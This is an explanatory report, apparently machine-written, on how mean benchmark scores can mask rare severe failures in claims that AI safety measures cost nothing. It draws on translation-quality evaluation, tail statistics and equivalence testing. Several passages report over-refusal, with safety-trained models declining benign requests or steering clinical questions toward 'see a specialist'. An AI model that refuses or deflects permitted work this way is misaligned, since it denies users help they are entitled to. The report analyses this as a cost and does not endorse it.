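# How average quality scores hide rare severe failures in claims that AI safety measures cost nothing

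## What it means to say that a safety measure costs nothing

An alignment tax is the loss of ability or usefulness that comes from making an AI model safer or better aligned with what people want from it. Developers of safety measures, which range from extra training to filters on a model's inputs and outputs, usually try to show that this tax is close to zero. Their evidence is most often an aggregate score, usually a mean, that summarises results on many test items before and after the change. This score falls when many answers get slightly worse but barely moves when a handful become dangerous. Machine translation researchers know this problem well, because a system whose translations almost always read smoothly can still occasionally give a patient the wrong information.

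Suppose a German medicine leaflet carries a dosing instruction that a professional translator renders as "Take one tablet every twelve hours with food." One machine translation reads "One tablet you must take each twelve hours, together with food," which is clumsy but harmless. Another reads "Take one tablet every two hours with food." This is good English, but a patient who follows it around the clock takes twelve tablets a day instead of two. Translators call this a critical error, a change of meaning that misleads and may have health, safety, legal or financial consequences. The broader term for AI systems is a severe failure, an output whose consequences are far worse than those of an ordinary mistake.

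BLEU, an automatic score from 2002 that researchers still use as a baseline, measures how many of the words and short word sequences in a machine translation also occur in the human translation. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the dangerous sentence shares 7 of its 8 words with the human translation, 5 of its 7 two-word sequences, 3 of its 6 three-word sequences and 1 of its 5 four-word sequences. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these four fractions, which is 0.5, or 50 on the usual 100-point scale. The clumsy but safe sentence shares 7 of its 11 words, 3 of its 10 two-word sequences and none of its longer sequences, so its raw score is zero. Common software smooths such zeros into small positive values, but the safe sentence still scores far below the dangerous one.

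### The alignment tax

The idea of an alignment tax came from the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the computer scientist Paul Christiano credited in an August 2019 talk. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* lists that talk as the first recorded use of the term. Christiano described the tax as the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent. Askell and colleagues (2021) used the term in experiments on language models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They studied simple measures such as prompting and wrote that larger models "do not incur significant alignment taxes", an early example of the kind of claim this report examines.

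Three months later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) explained that the size of the tax matters because developers may decline to adopt a high-tax technique, which would leave future, more capable systems unaligned. The paper presented its method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of outputs steer the training, as a low-tax technique. Anyone who wants a safety measure adopted therefore has a motive to report a low tax.

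Some writers use "alignment tax" more broadly. markovial, in *Alignment Tax*, includes developer time and extra computing. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separates the performance tax from the effort of aligning a model and the delay before release. The claims discussed here concern only the performance tax, which Leike defines separately for each capability. There is a performance tax on a capability if the aligned model performs worse on it than the unaligned model. He adds that standard benchmarks miss some of the loss, for instance when a model refuses legitimate requests, a fault known as over-refusal.

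In most experimental work the capability X drops out and a whole test suite takes its place. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, give the usual formula:

tax = Φ(model before; suite) − Φ(model after; suite)

Here Φ is an evaluation metric and the suite is a general collection of tests. A positive result means that the safety measure lowered the score. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds averaging into its definition of the "safety tax", which is the drop in a model's expected reward over a distribution of harmless reasoning problems, with any negative value set to zero. Under that definition, the safety tax is zero if a model gains on algebra exactly what it loses on dosage arithmetic.

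*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) defines a "safety cost" as the usefulness lost on benign queries, where a compliant answer is both safe and expected, so it counts over-refusal. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, objects that researchers use the term "alignment tax" informally and proposes a geometric definition. It treats safety and each skill as directions in the space of a model's internal states. The tax rate is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space that the skill directions span. It runs from 0, where safety and skill are independent, to 1, where any gain in safety requires a loss of skill. Each skill also has its own rate, the squared cosine of its angle to the safety direction, so the theory predicts uneven losses across skills. However, the skill directions come from whatever capability metric the researcher picks, and if that metric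 is a mean, a rare severe failure counts only as much as it does in the mean.

The formula applies to different kinds of safety measures. Sun, Zhang and colleagues divide them into post-training, which changes the model itself through RLHF or fine-tuning on chosen examples, and interventions at the time of use, such as an external guard that screens responses or "steering" that shifts the model's output distribution. Another kind of measure is to remove some of the training data. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that models trained on a filtered dataset became harder to attack "while preserving comparable capability". The "before" model also varies, since some researchers start from a model with no safety training, while others start from a commercial chat model that its developer has already made safer, so the formula captures only the additional tax.

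### From single answers to "preserved"

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, trained models to assess a user's intent and commit to complying or refusing before writing a reply. They write that "utility is preserved, at a modest cost in helpfulness that we quantify." The claim that utility is preserved rests on six public benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with the version of the method that needs no outside judge, the six-benchmark average was 66.3 before training and 66.8 after. It takes three inferences to get from a model's individual answers to the conclusion that utility is "preserved".

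The first combines the scores on individual items into a benchmark mean. On a typical benchmark, each answer is either right or wrong, and the score is the share of right answers. A wrong answer about a drug interaction lowers the score by the same amount as a wrong answer about a film.

A small drop in an average score can hide a larger loss on part of a test. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) tested a monitor that watches a model's conversation and feeds the model safety advice, and they concluded that it preserves general capabilities. Accuracy on MMLU, a large set of exam questions across many subjects, fell from 68.7% to 68.3%. But the monitor intervened on only 12.9% of the questions. If the other answers didn't change, accuracy on those questions fell by about three percentage points. Guo and colleagues examined the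 cases and, to their credit, reported that the losses were concentrated in professional law and medicine, where the monitor would treat a clinical exam question as a real consultation and advise seeing a specialist.

The second inference goes from benchmark means to a suite mean. A rise of 0.5 in an average of six benchmarks means that the six changes add up to 3 points. Each benchmark might have risen by half a point, or five might have risen by 3 points while the sixth fell by 12. The average is the same in both cases, though readers can check the separate results, which Ma and colleagues give in an appendix. In Guo and colleagues' results, changes did cancel out on a four-part test of multi-turn conversation. The overall score was 20.5% with and without the monitor, while one part rose by 4.8 points, another fell by 2.0 and a third fell by 0.9. Chance could easily produce shifts of that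 size on a small test, but the overall score would be the same if the shifts were not due to chance.

Averaging scores across benchmarks also gives individual questions weights that nobody chose. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the mean of eight benchmarks as a "composite capability score". The eight include AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions. If the evaluators run both in full and weight them equally, one AIME problem counts as much as about 400 MMLU-Pro questions.

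The main problem is the last inference, from the suite mean to "harmless", because it depends on what the suite leaves out. Ma and colleagues ran their safety and helpfulness tests in chat format, where their intervention is active, but ran the six capability benchmarks in a completion format that bypasses the chat template. When they gave the untrained model their new system prompt alone, its capability average stayed at 66.3, as one would expect when the test format omits the prompt. The average is therefore some evidence about whether training damaged the underlying model, but little evidence about how useful the defended assistant is to users.

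The same table shows that helpfulness fell. Over-refusal rose from 10.0% to 20.4% on XSTest and from 30.0% to 54.4% on XSB. With a second model, Qwen3-8B, the capability average fell by only 0.4 points, while over-refusal rose from 7.2% to 26.4% on XSTest and from 15.6% to 56.8% on XSB. Ma and colleagues disclose all of these results, but "modest" understates the increases.

A paper's conclusion can also be broader than its benchmarks support. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports "negligible changes" on two benchmarks, a gain of 1.3 points on a multilingual knowledge test and a loss of 0.8 on MATH-500. From these results and a low over-refusal rate of 5.0%, it concludes that the training works "without sacrificing general-purpose utility". On a 500-problem test, 0.8 points is a net loss of four problems. That is good evidence against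 a collapse in mathematics, but not evidence about medicine, law or translation. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* comes closer to what such data can support when it concludes that catastrophic loss of overall performance is not an obvious explanation for its main results.

Training methods can rely on averages too, not just reports of results. Sun, Liu and colleagues adjust each safety update so that, to a first approximation, it never lowers the mean reasoning score, and they describe this as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". The guarantee covers only the average over a batch of problems, so an update that helps one problem by 3 units and hurts another by 2 goes through unaltered, because it raises the average of the pair by half a unit. Sun, Zhang and colleagues protect several small datasets separately, each representing one ability such as coding or truthfulness.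 This prevents gains in one ability from offsetting losses in another, again to a first approximation, but gains on some items can still offset losses on others in the same dataset.

### How researchers score translations

Translation researchers' evaluations rely on a similar series of averages, and the researchers have spent years checking the steps against human judgement. Much of that work happens at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where teams enter automatic scoring tools in a shared competition. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compares the main kinds of tool.

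Reference-based metrics compare a machine translation with a human translation. BLEU matches words, while COMET uses a neural network tuned on people's ratings of earlier translations. The network turns the source, the machine translation and the human translation into lists of numbers that represent their content, and predicts a rating from them. COMET can therefore give a good score to a correct paraphrase that BLEU would penalise. Quality estimation metrics, such as COMET's relative COMETKiwi, judge the output against the source text alone. A live translation service has to use quality estimation to score its output, because nobody has yet translated the text its users type in.

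Researchers judge all these tools against human ratings. For most of the language pairs in 2025, annotators marked each error's span and severity, then scored the translation from 0% ("broken") to 100% ("perfect"). For two pairs they used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators also label each error's type and the score is calculated from fixed penalties, generally one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

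At the system level, a scoring tool has to identify the better of two translation systems over a whole test set, and its mistakes on single sentences can cancel out. At the segment level, it has to judge individual passages, often one sentence each. Lavie and colleagues found that scoring tools built on large language models led at the system level but underperformed at the segment level, where simpler similarity measures took the top places. They called the result surprising and asked for more analysis, but it is still a reason not to assume that a tool that ranks whole systems well can be trusted on single outputs. Claims of negligible cost are made at the system level, but the patient reading the leaflet depends on the translation of one segment.

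This record makes translation a useful comparison for AI safety. The 2025 competition covered 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems for each. Its annotators recorded each error and how severe it was, whereas multiple-choice benchmarks don't record severity.

The main limit of the comparison is that a translation can be checked against a source text. "Every two hours" is wrong because the German source has "every twelve hours". Somebody who asks a chatbot whether to worry about a headache supplies no such text, and two good doctors might answer differently, so an evaluator has to define a severe failure before counting any. Over-refusal is another difference, because a translation system nearly always returns something, whereas a safety measure may prevent a chatbot from answering. How much that matters depends on who asked. When Guo and colleagues' monitor prompts the model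 to recommend a specialist, the model loses a mark on an exam question, a nurse checking a dose at night may lose time that the patient needs, and a worried layperson may have received the best advice available.

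## What an average can and cannot rule out

Suppose an evaluator scores a chatbot's answers to 10,000 questions on a scale from 0 to 1, adds a safety filter, and scores the new answers to the same questions. With the filter, 300 answers each gain 0.1 and 60 answers each lose 0.5. The gains and losses each total 30 points, so the mean doesn't change.

The number of severe failures can change a great deal even when the average does not. Before the filter, for example, 10 answers might be severe failures that score 0.4, while 300 have small flaws and score 0.8, and the other 9,690 score 0.9. If the filter raises the 300 flawed answers to 0.9 but turns 60 good answers into severe failures, the average stays at 0.8965 while the number of severe failures rises from 10 to 70.

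| Score | Answers before | Answers after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9,690 | 9,930 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 0 |
| 0.4 (severe failure) | 10 | 70 |
| Mean | 0.8965 | 0.8965 |

Severe failures have risen sevenfold. A smaller rise could go unnoticed even if no gains offset it. Doubling the original number by adding ten severe failures would lower the mean by 0.0005, or 0.05 points on a 100-point scale, and papers often round scores to the nearest tenth of a point.

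### Gains and losses on right-or-wrong tests

When a benchmark marks each answer as right or wrong, the cancellation is easy to count. Let N be the number of items, b the number that go from right to wrong, and c the number that go from wrong to right. Items with the same result both times contribute nothing to the difference, so

change in accuracy = (c − b) / N

An item that changes in either direction is a flip, and the flip rate is (b + c) / N. The accuracy figures give the difference between b and c but not the value of either.

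Average scores before and after a change limit how many items a model can newly fail. If the model scores 90% both times, it must newly fail as many items as it newly gets right. New right answers can only come from the 10% of items it used to get wrong, so it can newly fail at most 10% of the test. On 10,000 items, that means anywhere from none to 1,000. In general, if accuracy is A before and B after, the newly failed share can't exceed the smaller of A and 1 − B. A model that scores 99% both times has newly failed at most 1% of the items, but one that scores 50% both times may now fail every item it used to get right.

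Many answers do flip while average scores stay stable. The best evidence comes from model compression, which saves memory and computing time, often by storing a model's internal numbers less precisely. Compression isn't a safety measure, but its developers make the same kind of claim about it. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, tested six compression schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original model's, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

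Gains and losses balance well even though there are more ways to spoil a right answer than to repair a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the model's confidence. When a model gets a multiple-choice question wrong, its top two options tend to have similar probabilities, so a small disturbance is more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. On a four-option question, a changed wrong answer has roughly a one in three chance of becoming right.

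In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) looked for the same pattern in 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, drawn from public test records. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different items right. The median flip rate across all 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 geography questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. Singh notes that an exact tie is more likely to occur by chance on such a small test.

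But a flip is not necessarily damage. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) made four changes to a model's set-up that in theory should make no difference, such as repeating the same run or moving to other hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of items still flipped because of tiny rounding errors. In the same study, two compressed versions of one model had nearly the same flip rate, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second had a statistically clear loss of accuracy. The flip rate therefore measures how much change an average might be hiding, but somebody has to read the newly failed answers to find out whether any of that change is dangerous.

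### When a mean is the right number

There is a good case for averages. A hospital that expects to translate a million sentences wants as little total harm as possible, and total harm is the mean harm per sentence times a million. If the scores measure harm, the mean weights a rare disaster in proportion to the harm it does. Someone who cares only about total harm should even accept a few additional severe failures if smaller harms fall by enough.

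Averages are also good for finding slight damage that affects many items. Kübler and colleagues detected a 0.3-point loss in a compressed model on a suite of about 20,000 items. A count of severe failures could easily miss such damage.

A mean of harm also limits how common severe harm can be. Let L be the harm from an output, which is never negative, and let s be the level at which harm counts as severe. Each output at or above that level contributes at least s to the total, and the other outputs contribute at least zero. The mean harm E[L] is therefore at least s times the probability of severe harm, and dividing by s gives Markov's inequality:

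P(L ≥ s) ≤ E[L] / s

In the example, if the loss on each answer is 1 minus its score, the mean loss is 0.1035 both before and after the filter, and a severe failure has a loss of 0.6. Markov's inequality therefore puts the share of severe failures at no more than 0.1035/0.6, or 17.25%. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, since it allows 1,725 severe failures when the real numbers are 10 and 70. It is loose because most of the mean loss comes from good answers, which each have a loss of 0.1.

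The result is different if the scores reflect harm. Suppose a good answer does no harm, a small flaw does 1 unit and a severe failure does 100. Mean harm then rises from 0.13 before the filter to 0.70 after it, and the inequality limits severe failures to at most 0.13% and 0.70% of answers, or 13 and 70 answers. An evaluator using these scores could see the problem from the average alone.

Benchmark points are a poor substitute for units of harm, because every wrong answer loses the same number of points. Even a correct answer in the wrong format can lose a full point. In an example from Singh, the same outputs for 1,000 school mathematics problems scored 23.2% under one rule for extracting the final answer and 56.6% under another. The stricter rule rejected answers such as "$18" because of the dollar sign. Markov's inequality still holds for a mean of such points, but it limits the number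 of lost points, not the amount of harm.

The inequality applies to the true mean over all uses, but an evaluator only has a sample. Suppose a failure that does 100 units of harm occurs once in 2,000 answers. The chance that it never appears in 1,000 independent answers is (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000, or about 61%. The failure adds 0.05 units to the true mean harm. In 61% of samples it adds nothing to the measured mean, and in the rest it adds at least 0.1 units, because one failure in 1,000 answers is twice the true rate. The errors would average out over many samples, but no single sample of this size can give the right figure.

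### Measures of the tail

The tail is the small share of outputs with the worst results. Several standard measures describe it, and they disagree about the example.

The **exceedance rate** is the share of outputs whose severity is at or above a stated level. With the level set at a loss of 0.6, the rate rises from 0.1% to 0.7%, which is the sevenfold increase. But it ignores how far an output exceeds that level, so an answer that injures one patient may count the same as one that injures fifty.

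A **quantile** is the loss that a given share of outputs stays at or below. The 95% quantile is 0.1 both before and after the filter. The 99% quantile falls from 0.2 to 0.1, an apparent improvement. It falls because the filter removed the small flaws and the 70 severe failures all lie in the worst 1% of outputs, above this quantile. The 99.5% quantile rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

The **worst-group score** is the lowest mean score among groups chosen by the evaluator, such as subjects or languages. Suppose the questions are divided into ten groups of 1,000, all the severe failures, old and new, concern medicines, and the small flaws are spread fairly evenly over the other nine groups. The medicines group has the lowest score both times, and its score drops from 0.895 to 0.865. But if every group contains one old severe failure, six new ones and 30 of the small flaws, each group's mean stays at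 0.8965. A worst-group score can therefore reveal severe failures only when they are concentrated in some of the chosen groups.

**Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) is the average loss within a stated worst share of cases. The 5% CVaR covers the worst 500 answers. Before the filter, these are 10 severe failures, all 300 flawed answers and 190 good ones, with an average loss of

(10 × 0.6 + 300 × 0.2 + 190 × 0.1) / 500 = 0.17

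After the filter, they are 70 severe failures and 430 good answers:

(70 × 0.6 + 430 × 0.1) / 500 = 0.17

A measure designed for the tail doesn't change either, because the 300 answers with small flaws were among the worst 5%. Removing those flaws offsets the new severe failures there, just as it does in the overall mean.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.1035 | 0.1035 |
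| Exceedance rate at a loss of 0.6 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 95% quantile of loss | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 99% quantile of loss | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 99.5% quantile of loss | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Worst-group score, severe failures in one group | 0.895 | 0.865 |
| Worst-group score, severe failures in all groups | 0.8965 | 0.8965 |
| 5% CVaR | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1% CVaR | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 0.1% CVaR | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A rare failure has little effect on a 5% CVaR, even with no gains to offset it. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers makes up only one-fiftieth of the worst 5%. If it adds 0.5 to the loss each time, it raises the 5% CVaR by at most 0.01. That is twenty times the 0.0005 it adds to the mean, but still easy to dismiss. In the example, the 1% CVaR nearly doubles, but the 0.1% CVaR doesn't reflect the 60 additional severe failures because it covers only the ten worst answers, which were all severe failures already.

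An evaluator who tries several levels after seeing the results could find one that shows a disaster and another that shows an improvement. Choosing the level in advance, based on what would count as harm, is safer. This is easiest with the exceedance rate, because its level is a degree of severity. Choosing a level for a quantile or a CVaR requires guessing how common the failures will be.

All of these measures depend on the prompts as well as the model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) defines an exceedance probability for a model together with a distribution of prompts, and its estimates varied substantially when the prompts changed. The paper also describes the basic difficulty with direct sampling. If a failure has probability p, a sample of N outputs contains N × p examples on average, so there are fewer cases to study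 at higher levels of severity. Specialised methods, including the paper's own, get around this by concentrating the sampling on severe behaviour.

### What a clean test proves

When an evaluator looks for a severe failure and finds none, the question is how common that failure could still be. Medical researchers have long faced the same question about side effects that never appear in a trial, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact answer.

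If the true failure rate is π and the n trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − π)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − π)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − π) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − π) is close to −π, so π is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If 1,000 answers contain no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. To exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 answers with no failures.

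A small sample with no failures is weak evidence that failures are rare. Carter and Woolson consider a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients, and ask how many patients a pilot study of a protective treatment would need. If seven patients take the treatment and all keep their hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence only that the rate of hearing loss is below 31%. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from so little data that a treatment is harmless.

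*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that drug regulators call for the same calculation when a side effect of interest never appeared during development, and that the rule also works for subgroups. In AI evaluations, a subgroup has fewer test questions than the full set, so a clean result on it rules out less. If only 500 of 10,000 test questions concern doses of medicine, a clean result rules out only failure rates above 0.6% on those questions, regardless of how good the other 9,500 answers are.

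The rule also assumes that the evaluator would recognise any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical studies, advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thorough the search was. If a checker catches only half of the severe failures, the bound on the true rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n, and 30,000 answers with no detected failures rule out only rates above 1 in 5,000.

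The weakest assumption for text is that errors are independent. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) points out that translation errors are neither independent nor evenly distributed, and some occur only because of an earlier error. Suppose an evaluator checks 300 medicine leaflets of 100 sentences each, and one misread abbreviation would ruin the dosing instructions throughout a leaflet. The evaluator has 300 independent trials for that error, not 30,000. Finding no such error limits the share of affected leaflets to about 1%.

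### Detecting an increase

A claim of negligible cost compares two versions of a model, which takes far more data than putting a limit on one. Suppose the severe failure rate rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000. An evaluator who tests each version on a separate random sample wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power) with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard formula for the number of items in each sample is

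n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is about 235,000 items for each version.

The reason is that even large samples contain few failures. With 235,000 items, the evaluator expects 23.5 failures from the old version and 47 from the new one. The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about √(23.5 + 47), or 8.4. The expected difference of 23.5 is 2.8 times as large, which matches the 1.96 + 0.84 in the formula. On a benchmark of 10,000 items, the evaluator would expect one failure from the old version and two from the new one, which is too few to show whether the failure rate changed.

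In a paired design, researchers test both versions on the same items and compare only the items whose results differ. This makes comparisons of ordinary accuracy scores much more precise. Kübler and colleagues show that if two models are equally accurate, the variance of the measured difference is the flip rate (the share of items whose results differ) divided by the number of items. With accuracy near 50% and a flip rate of 10%, that is a fifth of the variance from two independent samples, so a paired design needs only a fifth as many items for the same precision.

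Pairing helps more with severe failures when the same items fail both times. In the best case, every item that failed before still fails, and 1 item in 10,000 newly fails. Six new failures and no recoveries would then be a significant result, because six changes would all go in the same direction by chance only about 3% of the time (2 in 64). An evaluator needs about 79,000 items to have an 80% chance of seeing at least six new failures. If instead the old failures all disappear and twice as many occur on other items, pairing doesn't reduce the number of items needed, which is again about 235,000. Randomness in a model's outputs pushes the result towards this worse case.

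Another way to save effort is to drop items that are unlikely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times, with some randomness, on a test of about 12,000 questions and proposed removing the questions whose results never changed. This cut the test almost in half and kept most of the useful information about average accuracy. But when they compared a compressed model with the original, the shortened test contained only 2,116 of the 2,472 flips. This shortcut would be risky when looking for rare severe failures, because the missing 14% of flips come from questions that the model had seemed to handle consistently.

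### Showing that a change is small

Since small tests can't detect rare failures, comparisons often find "no significant difference". This means only that the data would be unsurprising if the two versions were equal. The data might be just as unsurprising if one version were much worse. In *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) say that treating such a result as "no effect" is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. This misreading favors badly designed studies, because testing fewer items makes a study less likely to find a difference.

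An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first chooses a margin m, the smallest change that would matter, and then assumes that the true change is at least that large until the data show otherwise. The usual form is TOST, short for two one-sided tests. One test tries to reject the hypothesis that the score fell by m or more, and the other tries to reject the hypothesis that it rose by m or more. If d is the measured change and SE its standard error, the two test statistics are

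(d + m) / SE and (d − m) / SE

In a large sample at the 5% level, the first test statistic must be above 1.645 and the second below −1.645. Both conditions hold exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −m and +m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

Suppose a score on a 500-problem test falls by 0.8 points, the same size as the MATH-500 result in the social engineering paper discussed earlier. In this example, 27 answers went from right to wrong and 23 from wrong to right. The standard error is √50/500, or 1.4 points, so the fall is far from statistically significant. The 90% interval runs from −3.1 to +1.5 points. An equivalence test with a margin of 2 points fails, because the data don't rule out a loss of 3 points, but a test with a margin of 5 points passes. A reader who sees only the word "equivalent"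 can't tell which margin the evaluator used.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes four possible outcomes, and the result in this example at a margin of 2 points, neither different nor equivalent, is one of them. A change can also be significant but not equivalent, equivalent but not significant, or both at once, when a very large sample reveals a real difference that is too small to matter. Undecided results are common. At the same margin, Singh found that 69% of the comparisons involving older compressed models and 78% of those involving newer ones showed neither equivalence nor a detectable difference.

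The required sample depends on the flip rate and the margin. Singh's formula for paired right-or-wrong results, which assumes that the true change is zero, is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × flip rate / m²

For MMLU, where the median flip rate in Singh's data was 14%, Singh's formula requires 2,164 questions for a margin of 2 points and four times as many for a margin of 1 point. These figures are too low for the two-sided test, which has to rule out both a loss and a gain larger than the margin. With that many questions, its power is about 60%, not 80%. Lakens's formula corrects for this by using 1.28 in place of 0.84, which raises the requirement by about 39%, to roughly 3,000 questions for the 2-point margin. Singh's formula is right for an evaluator who tests only against a loss. Lakens permits this one-sided test, and it suits safety measures well, since evaluators don't need to rule out a gain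 in capability.

Choosing the margin requires a judgement about consequences that statistics can't supply. For generic drugs, regulators require the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between the generic and the original to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. Tomek and colleagues recommend that researchers state their margin prominently and justify it. Language model developers rarely do, and none of the 16 claims about compressed models that Singh audited had a numerical margin set in advance. One exception in safety research is *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which applied TOST to preference training with a margin of 5 points.

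Lakens suggests that psychologists with no better basis for a margin use the smallest effect that their sample can reliably detect. That would be a bad rule for safety, because a developer who ran a smaller test would get a wider margin, even though the harm to a patient doesn't depend on the size of the test. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, describes alternatives to equivalence tests, including Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" with how well they fit some effect. Like equivalence tests, these alternatives apply only to the quantity that the researcher analyzes.

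This limitation matters most for rare failures. In the example with the safety filter, the 10,000 changes in score have a standard deviation of about 0.042, so on a 100-point scale the 90% interval for the change in the mean is about ±0.07 points. The filter would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.1 points, far stricter than anything in common use, even though it produces seven times as many severe failures. Testing the severe failure rate instead does not help if the margin stays at the customary 2 points, which would allow 200 more severe failures in a set that began with ten. The rate rose by 0.6 points, with a 90% interval from about 0.5 to 0.7, so the filter would pass that test as well.

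A suitable margin for severe failures might be 1 in 10,000, and the rule of three gives a practical way to test it. If an evaluator runs both versions on 30,000 independent items and finds none on which only the new version fails severely, the rate of new severe failures is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The overall rate of severe failures therefore can't have risen by more than that. If one new failure does appear, the evaluator would have needed about 47,000 items, with no second failure among them, to support the same claim.

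## Human error annotation and the choice of severity weights

Translation evaluators identify severe failures by judging the severity of each error, often with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). To turn these judgments into a score, they must choose a number for how much worse a dangerous error is than a clumsy one. Evaluators have chosen numbers from 4 to 100, and the choice can determine which of two translations scores higher.

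### From marked errors to a score

Lommel and colleagues set out the procedure. The annotator highlights the faulty words and gives the error a type, such as mistranslation, omission or awkward style. The annotator then picks one of four severity levels:

- **Neutral:** a matter of preference, which costs nothing.
- **Minor:** an error with limited impact on how usable or understandable the text is.
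- **Major:** an error that seriously affects whether readers can understand, trust or use the text.
- **Critical:** an error that makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or creates a risk of serious physical, financial or reputational harm.

The default severity weights, meaning the penalty points for each level, are 0, 1, 5 and 25. Evaluators can also give each type of error its own weight, so that inaccuracy costs more than bad style in a contract, but by default every type has a weight of 1. The evaluator multiplies the weights, adds up the penalties and divides by the length of the text:

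total penalty = sum over all errors of (severity weight × type weight)

score = 100 − 100 × total penalty / number of words

Suppose the medicine leaflet with the wrong dose has 1,000 words and no other errors. The one critical error adds 25 penalty points, so the leaflet scores 97.5. Whether it passes depends on the client's threshold. In examples from Lommel and colleagues, a buyer of legal translations might require 99.5, which allows 5 penalty points per 1,000 words. A buyer of technical help written by users for other users might accept 97.2, which allows 28. The leaflet would fail the first standard and pass the second.

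If the leaflet had 5,000 words, the same error would leave it with a score of 99.5, enough to pass even the legal standard. Dividing by length makes sense for awkward phrases, because readers expect more of them in a longer text, but 4,000 more words of good translation don't make the wrong dose safer. Many quality systems therefore fail any text with a single critical error, whatever its score.

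### The study behind WMT's weights

MQM became the official method of human evaluation at WMT in 2021. Researchers there use the version from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), a study of whether cheaper human ratings had been ranking translation systems correctly.

The researchers collected ten translations of each news segment from the 2020 competition, which had 1,418 segments for English to German and 2,000 for Chinese to English. The German set had seven machine translations and three human ones, one of which was an existing translation reworded as much as possible. The English set had eight machine translations and two human ones. Six professional translators worked on each language pair. Each segment was annotated by three of them, who could see the whole document but not which system had produced the translation.

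The new rankings differed sharply from WMT's original ones, which came from crowd workers for Chinese to English and from a mix of researchers and translators for English to German. WMT's raters had put the German paraphrase last of ten, but the MQM annotators put it third, behind the other two human translations. For Chinese to English, the two rankings were negatively correlated. The only human translation in WMT's ranking came last of nine there but second of ten under MQM, behind the other human translation, while one machine system fell from second to ninth.

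Part of the change came from who did the rating. Freitag and colleagues asked a separate group of professionals to score each segment from 0 to 6 without marking errors. This group too ranked every human translation above every machine translation, but their scores for single segments correlated with the MQM scores at only about 0.5.

The annotations also showed that machine translation errors were spread unevenly across documents. In German, the human translations had a penalty equal to about one minor error per segment in nearly every document. The machine translations came close to that in some documents and did much worse in others, and all the systems tended to do badly on the same documents.

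Two of the study's design choices matter for safety. First, Freitag and colleagues dropped the Critical level. They argued that its definition often depends on context and that annotators of general news would find the line between Major and Critical highly subjective. Second, they chose the weight of a major error by its effect on the ranking of systems. They fixed a minor error at 1 point, tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error, and resampled the data to see how stable the ranking was at each weight. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart. The penalty is only 0.1 points for a minor punctuation error and 25 points, the maximum for any segment, for a segment too garbled to annotate.

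### What a ranking tool loses as a safety test

The weight of 5 for a major error was sensible for deciding which system translates news best. It was not an estimate of how much harm such an error does, and choosing weights to keep rankings stable discourages weights that would reflect rare, serious harm.

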